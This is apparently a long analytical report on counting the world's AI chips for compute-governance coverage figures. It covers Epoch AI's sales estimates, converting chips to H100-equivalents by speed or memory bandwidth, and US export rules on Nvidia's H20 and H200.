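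Indirect estimates can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI first put the total at about 2.5 million, mainly by estimating how many were in the huge data centres Amazon runs for Anthropic and what share of all Trainium2 chips those were. In January 2026 Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44%. The new figure could still be off by perhaps 10%, because "landed" might mean either delivered or running. Estimates of Amazon's older AI chips range from 200,000 to 1 million, and as of February 2026 Epoch AI did not count the newer Trainium3.

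For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ by a factor of four for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, largely because SemiAnalysis published the most detail. Its 90% interval for the chips' computing power, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, doesn't account for the possibility that the Commerce Department was right. The disagreement would matter a lot to a treaty verifier, since these chips would count toward the uncovered share.

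Cambricon publishes the most useful accounts of any of these companies. Its 2025 annual report lists 117,436 units sold, including small chips for edge devices such as cameras. Those small chips brought in 3.39 million yuan, and Epoch AI estimates from the previous year's accounts that they sell for about 471 yuan each. That implies sales of about 7,200 edge chips and 110,200 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's data-centre chip. However, Cambricon's count matters least, because at about 0.26 H100e per chip, its whole year of sales comes to less than 30,000 H100e.

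AMD disclosed that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. Epoch AI's estimates of the AI share of that combined revenue range from 25% to 53% for individual quarters of 2025.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon ones, although it seems to have written that ranking before Amazon's disclosure. The width of its published intervals, relative to the count, also differs between makers. The interval is 467,000 to 647,000 chips for Nvidia's H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2024, and 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025, when production was just starting. An analyst repeating a coverage calculation with low and high counts should use each maker's own range, not one percentage for all of them.

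### What the inventory leaves out

Some of the gaps make the world total too low and others make it too high:

| Gap | Likely size | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq | Less than 10% of world computing power, in Epoch AI's judgement | Too low |
| Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU | $2–3 billion of sales in 2023, by one forecast | Adds 65,000–100,000 H100s that don't exist and omits the L40s that do |
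| Early years: before 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the rest | Small, because sales were much lower then | Slightly too low |
| Chips that owners have retired | At most about 4% of chips and 1.4% of computing power, if every chip sold in 2022 had gone by the end of 2025 | Slightly too high |
| Time between sale and use | 4–8 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Too high as a total of running chips |

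The L40 entry follows from the method. Epoch AI sets L40 sales to zero, so the money they earned stays in the H100's share of revenue and turns into extra H100s. (The inventory also leaves out gaming and other consumer GPUs, which is a question of what belongs in the denominator more than of missing data.)

The smaller designers could matter more than the others, because a US or Nvidia-only mechanism might not reach any of their chips. If *m* is the missing share of the true total and the mechanism covers none of the missing chips, then:

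$$C_{\text{true}} = C \cdot (1 - m)$$

With *m* at 10%, a coverage figure of 30% falls to 27%. Epoch AI bases its 10% ceiling partly on supply-chain research and partly on the reasoning that people would have heard more about any other designer as big as AMD. The ceiling applies to computing power, so the missing share of chips could be higher. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of the H100's speed.

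The chips in Epoch AI's table for 2022 total about 870,000, or some 280,000 H100e. Even if all of them had been retired by the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen only slightly. Retirements will matter more when the much larger batches from 2024 and 2025 wear out.

The time between sale and use is a bigger issue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia also often sells to server makers first, so it can book a sale before the eventual owner receives the chips.

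This delay limits what some mechanisms can cover. Location software, for example, works only on a chip with power and a network connection. Measured against all chips sold, it could have covered at most 80% of computing power at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or 60% if it was two quarters. Counting only running chips would remove this limit, but it would also leave out the chips in warehouses and on lorries, which are the easiest to divert.

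### Why smuggled chips are already in the total

Sales figures already include smuggled chips, so adding a separate estimate of them to the total would count them twice. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its direct customer, wherever the chip goes next. Smuggling changes which country a chip should be counted under and whether governance mechanisms actually cover it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip owners gives a median estimate of 400,000 H100e for Chinese customers' official purchases from Nvidia since 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute is higher, at 660,000 H100e, so smuggled chips may well provide more compute in China than legal ones. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Trade records show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China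 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

According to sales records, many of these chips are in countries where an export rule or Nvidia's software requirement would apply. Suppose the records show 3 million H100e in such countries, out of a world total of 20 million, so that coverage appears to be 15%. If 660,000 of those H100e are really in China, where nobody can check them, the world total is still 20 million but only 2.34 million are covered, or 11.7%.

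Dividing the total among owners or countries can also introduce errors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the owners database included Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until April 2026, once under Oracle and again under "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. An analyst can catch this kind of error by checking that the parts add up to the sales total.

### The world total and how fast it grows

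The estimate of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 dates from May 2026 and has no published uncertainty range. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for single chips and quarters extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. The total should be more certain because separate errors partly cancel, though they wouldn't if, for example, all the Nvidia prices were too low.

Growth figures are easy to misread because some describe the total stock of compute and others describe sales. In 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from 29 October 2026, is that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

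The stock and sales can grow at different rates for a while. If *S* is the stock at the start of a year and *A* is the compute added during it, the stock grows by a factor of:

$$G = \frac{S + A}{S} = 1 + \frac{A}{S}$$

After a surge in sales, *A* is large compared with everything sold before, so the stock grows faster than sales do. This happened after 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew at about sixfold a year. If sales then settle into steady growth, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to match. The rows for 2024 and 2025 below follow from Epoch AI's figures, and the later rows assume that annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold:

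| Year | Compute added (million H100e) | Growth in additions | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | | 6.7 | |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.7× | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 2.5× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 2.5× | 137 | 2.6× |

The stock at the end of 2026 would therefore be about 53 million H100e. If additions grew only twofold in 2026, it would be about 47 million, and if they grew threefold, 60 million. Quarterly data support the middle value. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists Nvidia's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the makers it includes, so that total was about 4.5 million. If shipments grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would add 33 million over the four quarters of 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs have grown at about that rate so far. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of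 them in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

Emberson's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) came from a trend line through quarterly sales since 2022. That period includes the 2023 surge, so the estimate is too high for projections from 2026 onwards. On the newer figures, a fixed set of chips that made up 30% of the stock at the end of 2025 would make up about 11% a year later, compared with 9% on the older estimate.

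Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find the evidence statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips, but the sales data behind these growth rates don't include them yet because Nvidia hadn't recorded any revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

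## Counting chips or weighting them by computing speed

A plain count gives equal weight to a B300 and a TPU v5e, a small chip that Google designed for cheap inference. Epoch AI rates the B300 at about 2.5 H100e and the TPU v5e at about 0.2, so the B300 is about 12 times as fast.

### What a plain count is good for

Counting suits any task that takes the same effort per chip. A register needs one entry for each serial number, and an inspector needs about as long to find and scan an old A100 as a new B300. Nobody has to look up a chip's speed first, so an owner can't dispute the total by disputing a datasheet. (The parties do have to agree on what one chip is, since Nvidia counts each half of a Blackwell package as a GPU.)

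Inspectors can also use counts to plan random checks. Suppose a share *f* of the chips registered at a site is missing, and inspectors look for *k* serial numbers picked at random. The chance that they discover at least one missing chip is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site should have 10,000 chips or 100,000. But someone who diverts chips would probably take the fast ones. Inspectors could respond by sampling fast chips at a higher rate, but they would then need to know each chip's speed.

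Counts are a poor guide to what a set of chips can do. According to Epoch AI's table from January 2026, Google received about 1.45 million TPU v5e chips during 2024, and Nvidia sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s. A governance mechanism that applied only to the TPUs would cover 35% of these chips by count but 10% by computing speed.

The gap can also widen quickly. The average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 was about 21% faster than in the second, an increase that a chip count would not capture. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, attributes it to a shift towards more powerful chips.

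### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Converting to H100e means dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second according to *AI Accelerator Comparison Tables* (2024):

| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| B200, sold alone | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| B200, in a GB200 system | about 4,950 | 2.5 |
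| Huawei 910C | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 |

The B200 has two rows because Nvidia rates it 10% higher in GB200 systems. Most B200s go into those systems, so Epoch AI uses the higher rate for every B200. The 910C has no published 8-bit rate, so Epoch AI assumes it runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Its 16-bit rate is usually given as 780 to 800 trillion operations per second.

Dense and sparse rates are easy to confuse, and on Nvidia's chips the sparse rate is twice the dense one. The table in ML Hyperpolyglot's *Accelerators* lists a sparse rate for the H100 (3,958) and a dense rate for the B200 (4,500). Dividing 4,500 by 3,958 makes a B200 worth 1.14 H100e, half the correct value. An inventory that used this figure would understate the coverage of any mechanism introduced with Blackwell.

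### Total processing performance

US export rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

If a chip can work at several precisions, the rules use the highest result. The H100 gets 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 at 16 bits. Most chips get the same result at both precisions, because halving the bits usually doubles the rate. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 therefore usually gives its value in H100e. For example, Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, or 0.15 H100e, and comparing the two chips' computing speeds directly gives the same value.

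Google's TPU v4 is an exception because ML Hyperpolyglot lists it at the same speed, 275 trillion operations per second, at both 16 and 8 bits. It counts as 0.14 H100e by its 8-bit rate, but its TPP is 275 × 16 = 4,400, or 0.28 of an H100's. An analyst who used TPP to convert chips to H100e would give every TPU v4 twice the weight that Epoch AI does.

Totals in H100e can also differ because they include different chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts chips to H100e using TPP and counts only those with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. That rule excludes the H20 and the TPU v5e, whose TPP is about 3,100. In Epoch AI's table, these two models added 2.4 million chips in 2024, nearly as many as the H100 and H200, but only about 430,000 H100e, or about 9% of the compute added that year. A minimum speed can therefore change a chip count much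 more than it changes a total weighted by computing speed.

The export thresholds are set in TPP, so an analyst needs each chip's TPP to work out whether the rules cover it, even if the final sum is in H100e. IFP calculated that the H100 and H200 exceeded the TPP thresholds then in force by almost ten times. A modest change in the thresholds wouldn't alter whether those two chips are covered, but it could easily alter whether the H20 is.

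### What happens when the precision changes

Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that major labs now use this precision for training and that it is common in inference. The next table gives each chip's speed relative to an H100 at three precisions.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | no listed rate |
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 0.20 | no listed rate |
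| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 (integers only) |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 4.55 |

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the last column uses its 8-bit rate as the baseline.

The TPU v5e is 43% faster than the TPU v4 at 8 bits but 28% slower at 16 bits. The ratios between the Nvidia chips' speeds are the same at both precisions, so the choice of precision hardly matters for a mostly Nvidia inventory.

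The choice between 8 and 4 bits matters much more, because SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits. If the world had two H100s for every B200, a mechanism that exists only on B200s would cover 33% of chips by count, 53% of computing speed at 8 bits, and 69% at 4 bits.

The 69% figure is meaningful only if developers use 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence that anyone had used Blackwell's low-precision features at scale, though it said some might in 2026. Training and inference could also move to 4 bits at different times. For now, 8-bit speed seems the better default, with the 4-bit figure reported beside it when most of the covered chips are Blackwell or newer.

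The default precision will eventually go out of date, as earlier ones did. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on dedicated matrix units made chips about ten times as fast, whereas halving the bits alone would have made them only twice as fast. Changing the reference precision partway through a coverage series could therefore create a jump unrelated to governance. When the reference changes, the analyst should recalculate the earlier years too.

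### How uncertain the specifications are

Nvidia publishes detailed datasheets, but the speeds of Chinese chips are less certain. Sources usually list Huawei's 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its variants range from 280 to 400 trillion. Doubling that range for 8-bit arithmetic gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100e, and Epoch AI's central value is about 0.35.

Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has three published specifications, and each gives a different answer:

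| Specification | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits | 512 / 1,979 | 0.26 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 4,493 / 15,832 | 0.28 |
| 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 345 × 16 / 15,832 | 0.35 |

Epoch AI uses the first figure, which is the lowest. If the third is right, Cambricon's chips provide about 35% more compute than Epoch AI's database shows.

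These gaps hardly affect a world total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 600,000 of the 910B by the end of March 2026. Rating all of them at the top of the range instead of the bottom would add about 73,000 H100e, less than half a per cent of the 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. The dispute over how many chips Huawei made in 2025 is much more important. Specifications matter more for an estimate of the uncovered compute in China alone, because the total there is much smaller.

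### Peak speed and achieved speed

No real training run reaches a chip's peak rate, because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The usual measure of the difference is *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If a model has *P* parameters and processes *T* tokens a second on *n* chips with a peak rate of *R* each, then:

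$$\text{MFU} \approx \frac{6PT}{nR}$$

Meta reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. CoreWeave has reported more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and puts the usual range for public benchmarks at 35–45%. Less carefully tuned work can fall to 10–20%. Dean's forecast assumes 40%, which is reasonable for a well-run training project but high as an average for every chip in the world.

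An MFU figure also depends on whether it is measured against the chip's 16-bit or 8-bit peak speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 16-bit arithmetic and measured an MFU of 38–43% against the H100's 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak, which H100e uses, is twice as high, so the same run achieved about 19–22% of it. Meta's figure is therefore not directly comparable with a lab's 8-bit figure.

For a coverage figure, low utilisation does no harm if it affects covered and uncovered chips equally, because it cancels out of the fraction. If the covered chips achieve a share *u*₁ of their peak and the uncovered ones *u*₂, the earlier formula becomes:

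$$\frac{C}{1-C} = r \cdot \frac{u_1}{u_2} \cdot \frac{N}{1-N}$$

In the earlier example, an eighth of the chips supplied a third of the computing speed. If those chips ran at 45% of their peak and the others at 30%, they would supply 43% of the achieved speed.

Such a difference is most likely with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Peak rates therefore probably overstate what Huawei's chips contribute today. A treaty verifier might still prefer peak rates, since software can improve without any new chips. A team that raised its MFU from 20% to 40% would double its effective compute, and a hardware inventory would not show the change.

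### Can one number describe a chip?

Critics of FLOP/s as a measure argue that AI chips are becoming too different for one number to describe them. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, for example, uses tensor contractions where a GPU would use ordinary matrix multiplications, and can do more work for each piece of data it moves. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform divides inference between two groups of chips, each suited to one stage, so a system can produce more output without a higher peak speed. Some designs avoid the usual memory limits by putting fast memory on the processor itself. The critics want analysts to model each type of chip separately and track whatever limits its performance.

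Epoch AI partly accepts this, warning that an H100e from an AMD MI300X may be more or less useful than one from a Google TPU v6 or a B300, depending on the task. It considers the conversion most accurate for training. Agentic inference capacity has grown much faster than 8-bit compute, which fits that view.

Still, a coverage figure needs a weight for every chip in the denominator, and peak speed is the best-documented one. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators, takes computing speeds from datasheets but leaves many other columns empty because the information is unavailable or doesn't apply. Using peak speed also lets other analysts reproduce the result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adopts Epoch AI's definition of H100e to keep its estimates consistent across chip generations, although it too warns that FLOP/s alone is an incomplete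 measure.

Modelling each design separately would be useful for forecasting, but a single coverage figure would still need a common unit, so someone would have to decide how many GPUs one RNGD is worth. The unusual designs are also a small part of the total so far, since all the designers missing from Epoch AI's inventory probably account for less than 10% of world computing power. The objection therefore doesn't yet justify abandoning the measure for a figure about training, though it is a reason to state the measure clearly.

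### Electricity as an outside check

Power is the only quantity here that outsiders can estimate without the owner's cooperation, because a data centre needs visible cooling equipment and a large electricity supply. A chip's *thermal design power*, roughly the most power it can draw continuously, is 700 watts for an H100. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the combined thermal design power of its AI chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity.

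The conversion from power to computing speed depends on the chips inside. Using Epoch AI's ratings, 100 megawatts of rated chip power could mean any of these:

| Chip | Rated power | Number of chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 143,000 | 143,000 |
| Huawei 910B | 400 W | 250,000 | 88,000 |
| H20 | 400 W | 250,000 | 37,000 |

Efficiency also improves over time. Dean estimated that each H100e needed 1,300 watts of total power in 2023 and projected 700 watts for 2026, so a gigawatt of data centres would support almost twice as much computing in 2026 as in 2023.

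The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the chips in Epoch AI's global inventory needed more than 10 gigawatts. If that is their rated power, the buildings housing them would need roughly 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates power from its estimates of chip numbers, so the power figure can help check the inventory only if someone compares it with electricity data from another source.

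Single sites offer a better test. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the outside:

1. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around each building. The type, size and number of units indicate how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore how much power its computers can use.
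2. They excluded one zone because its buildings, though nearly identical to the others, had far fewer cooling towers. That left four finished buildings with a capacity of 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as moving fans and water vapour above the towers, and concluded that three of the four were running.
4. They estimated which chips Huawei could have installed, using its sales over time and a four-month delay between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B.
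5. They converted the chips into H100e and got 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts, after allowing for the unopened building and a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. At Epoch AI's power ratings, the chips themselves would use about 77 of those megawatts.

The fourth step relies on sales estimates, so the result can't fully test them. It does show that they are plausible, since one of China's largest AI data centres would contain about 11% of the 910C chips sold. The method can check an owner's declaration only roughly. If Huawei declared 20,000 H100e at Horinger, the images would give inspectors good reason to doubt it, but they would be consistent with a declaration of either 50,000 or 120,000.

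## Using high-bandwidth memory as the measure

The chips that run a language model have to hold its weights, the numbers that training produces, in memory, along with the working data for every conversation in progress. They also have to read this data quickly enough to keep their arithmetic units from sitting idle.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text. Ma and Patterson explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that a model processes a whole prompt at once, so a chip can do many operations with each byte it fetches from memory. But the model generates its reply one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each step. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that generating the reply takes roughly 100 times as much data per operation as processing the prompt. DeepSeek used ten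 times as many servers to generate replies as to process prompts when it deployed its V3 model. A total in FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how much text a set of chips can produce.

### From model size to chips and tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At 8 bits each, its weights take 405 GB. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, model a system that serves it to 32 users, each with a conversation of about 64,000 tokens. The working data comes to about 17 GB per user, or 541 GB for all 32, so the chips must hold 946 GB. (The paper gives 881 GB because it uses binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.)

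Write *M* for that total, *m* for one chip's memory, *b* for its bandwidth and *n* for the number of chips. Each step reads everything once and gives every user one token, so:

$$n \ge \frac{M}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{tokens per second per user} \le \frac{n \, b}{M}$$

For three of Nvidia's Hopper chips, this gives:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Fewest chips | Top rate per user (tokens/s) | Top rate for all users, per chip (tokens/s) |
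|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 12 | 42 | 113 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 7 | 36 | 162 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 10 | 42 | 135 |

Neither formula includes computing speed, because it isn't the bottleneck here. With 32 users, Davies and colleagues calculate that the model needs about 42 operations for each byte it reads. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be busy about 7% of the time. Even the H20, a much slower chip, can do 74 operations per byte read, which is more than the model needs.

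Real systems fall short of these limits. Chips that share a model have to wait for one another. In Davies and colleagues' performance model, going from 8 chips to 128 makes Llama only 9 times as fast for a single user, although total bandwidth is 16 times as high. Software causes delays too. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one conversation at a time. Nvidia's cheap L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27% because the host processor couldn't issue instructions fast enough. For that kind of work, comparing peak bandwidth overstates the H100's advantage over the L4 by a factor of three. These delays should matter less for large models with many users, since each step takes longer.

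### Capacity and bandwidth as separate measures

Capacity, in gigabytes, determines which models a set of chips can hold and how few chips a given model needs. It suits a verifier worried about someone running a stolen or unregistered model on hidden hardware. In the example above, seven missing H200s would be enough. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how fast the chips can generate text, so it suits an estimate of how many users or AI agents the uncovered remainder could serve.

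The two measures give similar weights to some chips and not to others. This table shows each chip's weight relative to an H100:

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| B200 | 2.27–2.5 | 2.25 | 2.39 |

If the world's chips were all H100s and B200s, a mechanism on the B200s would get almost the same coverage figure under all three measures. But the B200's successor, the B300, has 288 GB of memory, which gives it a weight of 3.6 by capacity but only about 2.5 by speed.

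Over a longer period, speed has grown faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Older chips therefore tend to make up a larger share of the total when it is measured by bandwidth rather than speed, which lowers the coverage figure for a mechanism that exists only in new chips.

### The H20 and US export policy

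Nvidia's H20, the slower chip it made for China, counts as 0.15 of an H100 by computing speed. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, at up to 4.0 TB/s according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Switching from computing speed to memory bandwidth therefore multiplies the H20's weight by eight.

Measuring by memory instead of computing speed can change a coverage figure substantially. The H20 made up about a third of the chips Nvidia sold in the quarter that ended in April 2025. If the Blackwell chips sold that quarter were all B200s and the other Hopper chips were all H200s, the H20 provided 3% of the computing speed but 21% of the memory, by either capacity or bandwidth. A mechanism on every chip except the H20 would then have covered 97% of that quarter's sales by computing speed and 79% by memory bandwidth.

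In November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that it would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* later argued for blocking it, citing 20% higher peak output and a 25% shorter wait between tokens when few people share the chip. The 20% higher output nearly matches the bandwidth ratio of 1.19, as the formula predicts if memory is the only bottleneck.

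On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

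The policy reversed within months. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce. The Institute for Progress objected to the pending export of more than 1.3 million H20s. The combined speed of 1.3 million H20s equals that of about 195,000 H100s, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.55 million. Much of the disagreement over how serious the sale was is about which of these numbers is relevant, and that depends on whether the buyers wanted to train models or run them.

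By January 2026 the US rules included memory explicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the standard type of computer memory, and it includes HBM. The H200 met both limits and the B200 exceeded both, so the memory limit made no difference for these two chips. The memory limit would exclude a chip with the H20's TPP and twice its bandwidth, which a TPP limit alone would let through.

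The same rule capped exports of each product at half of its US sales, measured in TPP. The choice of measure doesn't affect this cap, because every unit of a product counts equally. It would have mattered for a cap on all products together, because an exporter could have used such a cap to sell slow chips with a lot of memory.

These thresholds date from January. The United States issued new chip export rules on 16 November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia said a day later that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter.

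### Two chips with the same speed

Comparing the H100 and H200 gives the clearest view of what memory adds, because both use the same processor die. IFP notes that the H100 has five HBM stacks, while the H200 has six of a newer type. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same 8-bit computing speed for both, but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth for the H200. It attributes the H200's continued sales after Blackwell arrived to its faster text generation.

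The H100 and H200 have the same computing speed, so measures based on speed don't distinguish between them. If a mechanism covers every H200 and no H100s, and there are equal numbers of each, its coverage is 50% by chip count or computing speed, 59% by memory bandwidth and 64% by memory capacity. This difference matters for inference, but should matter little for training runs limited by computing speed.

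The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the H200 had over six times the processing power of the H20, the alternative for Chinese buyers. But the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher, so allowing H200 sales was a large concession on training and, per chip, a much smaller one on running models.

### Epoch AI's estimate of bandwidth shipped

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI in March, puts the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1-fold a year. This is still the latest published total. Epoch AI calls it a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

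Dividing 70 million TB/s by the H100's 3.35 TB/s gives about 21 million H100s, close to the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates from computing speed. The two measures therefore give similar world totals in H100s, but different shares for particular groups of chips.

Bandwidth also seems to have grown faster than computing speed, which grew 3.3-fold a year on Emberson's trend. That would reverse the pattern from 2012 to 2022, when speed grew faster, but the uncertainty ranges of the two growth rates overlap. If total bandwidth grew 2.7-fold in 2026, as projected earlier for computing speed, it would reach about 190 million TB/s by the end of the year. If it grew 4.1-fold, it would reach 287 million TB/s.

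The basic method multiplies the number of chips shipped each quarter by each chip's bandwidth. The counts come from Epoch AI's sales data. Most bandwidths come from datasheets, but the figures for Huawei's and Amazon's chips are estimates. Nvidia's revenue reports don't separate the H100 from the H200, which makes it harder to measure memory but not speed, because the two chips have the same processing speed but different memory.

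Epoch AI estimated the split with an S-shaped curve, the usual shape when a new product replaces an old one. If *t* is time, the H200's share of shipments is:

$$s(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *t*₀ is the midpoint of the change, *k* is its speed and *L* is the share at which it levels off. Epoch AI drew many random values for the three and gave more weight to those that fitted six pieces of public evidence:

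- The H200's share was about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, when mass production began.
- It was about 25% in the third quarter.
- It was about 55% in the fourth, after delays to Blackwell.
- It was about 85% in the first quarter of 2025.
- Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s in total.
- It had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the four shares from news and analysts' reports that mostly described the change in words rather than numbers. The 2 million total is questionable. Epoch AI derived it from a report that China might receive up to 1 million H200s and from the 50% cap in the January rule. That cap applies to US sales, so the calculation implies 2 million H200s sold in the United States, but Epoch AI treats 2 million as all the H200s ever made, including about 700,000 that Nvidia hadn't sold.

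The split between H100s and H200s hardly affects the result. Counting 700,000 chips as H200s instead of H100s adds about 1 million TB/s, or 1.5% of the total, and counting all 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's model that way would add about 6 million TB/s. The split would matter far more for a mechanism that covered only one of the two chips.

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 68 to 75 million TB/s, which it got by varying its assumptions about which versions of each chip companies bought. The range is narrow for an inventory that depends on reported prices, so an analyst would be wise to use a wider one.

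### Counting stacks at the source

Memory has an advantage over computing speed as a measure because very few companies make the physical part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the producers of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips. A count of HBM stacks therefore consists almost entirely of parts for AI chips, while a count of advanced logic wafers would consist mostly of parts for phones, PCs and other products.

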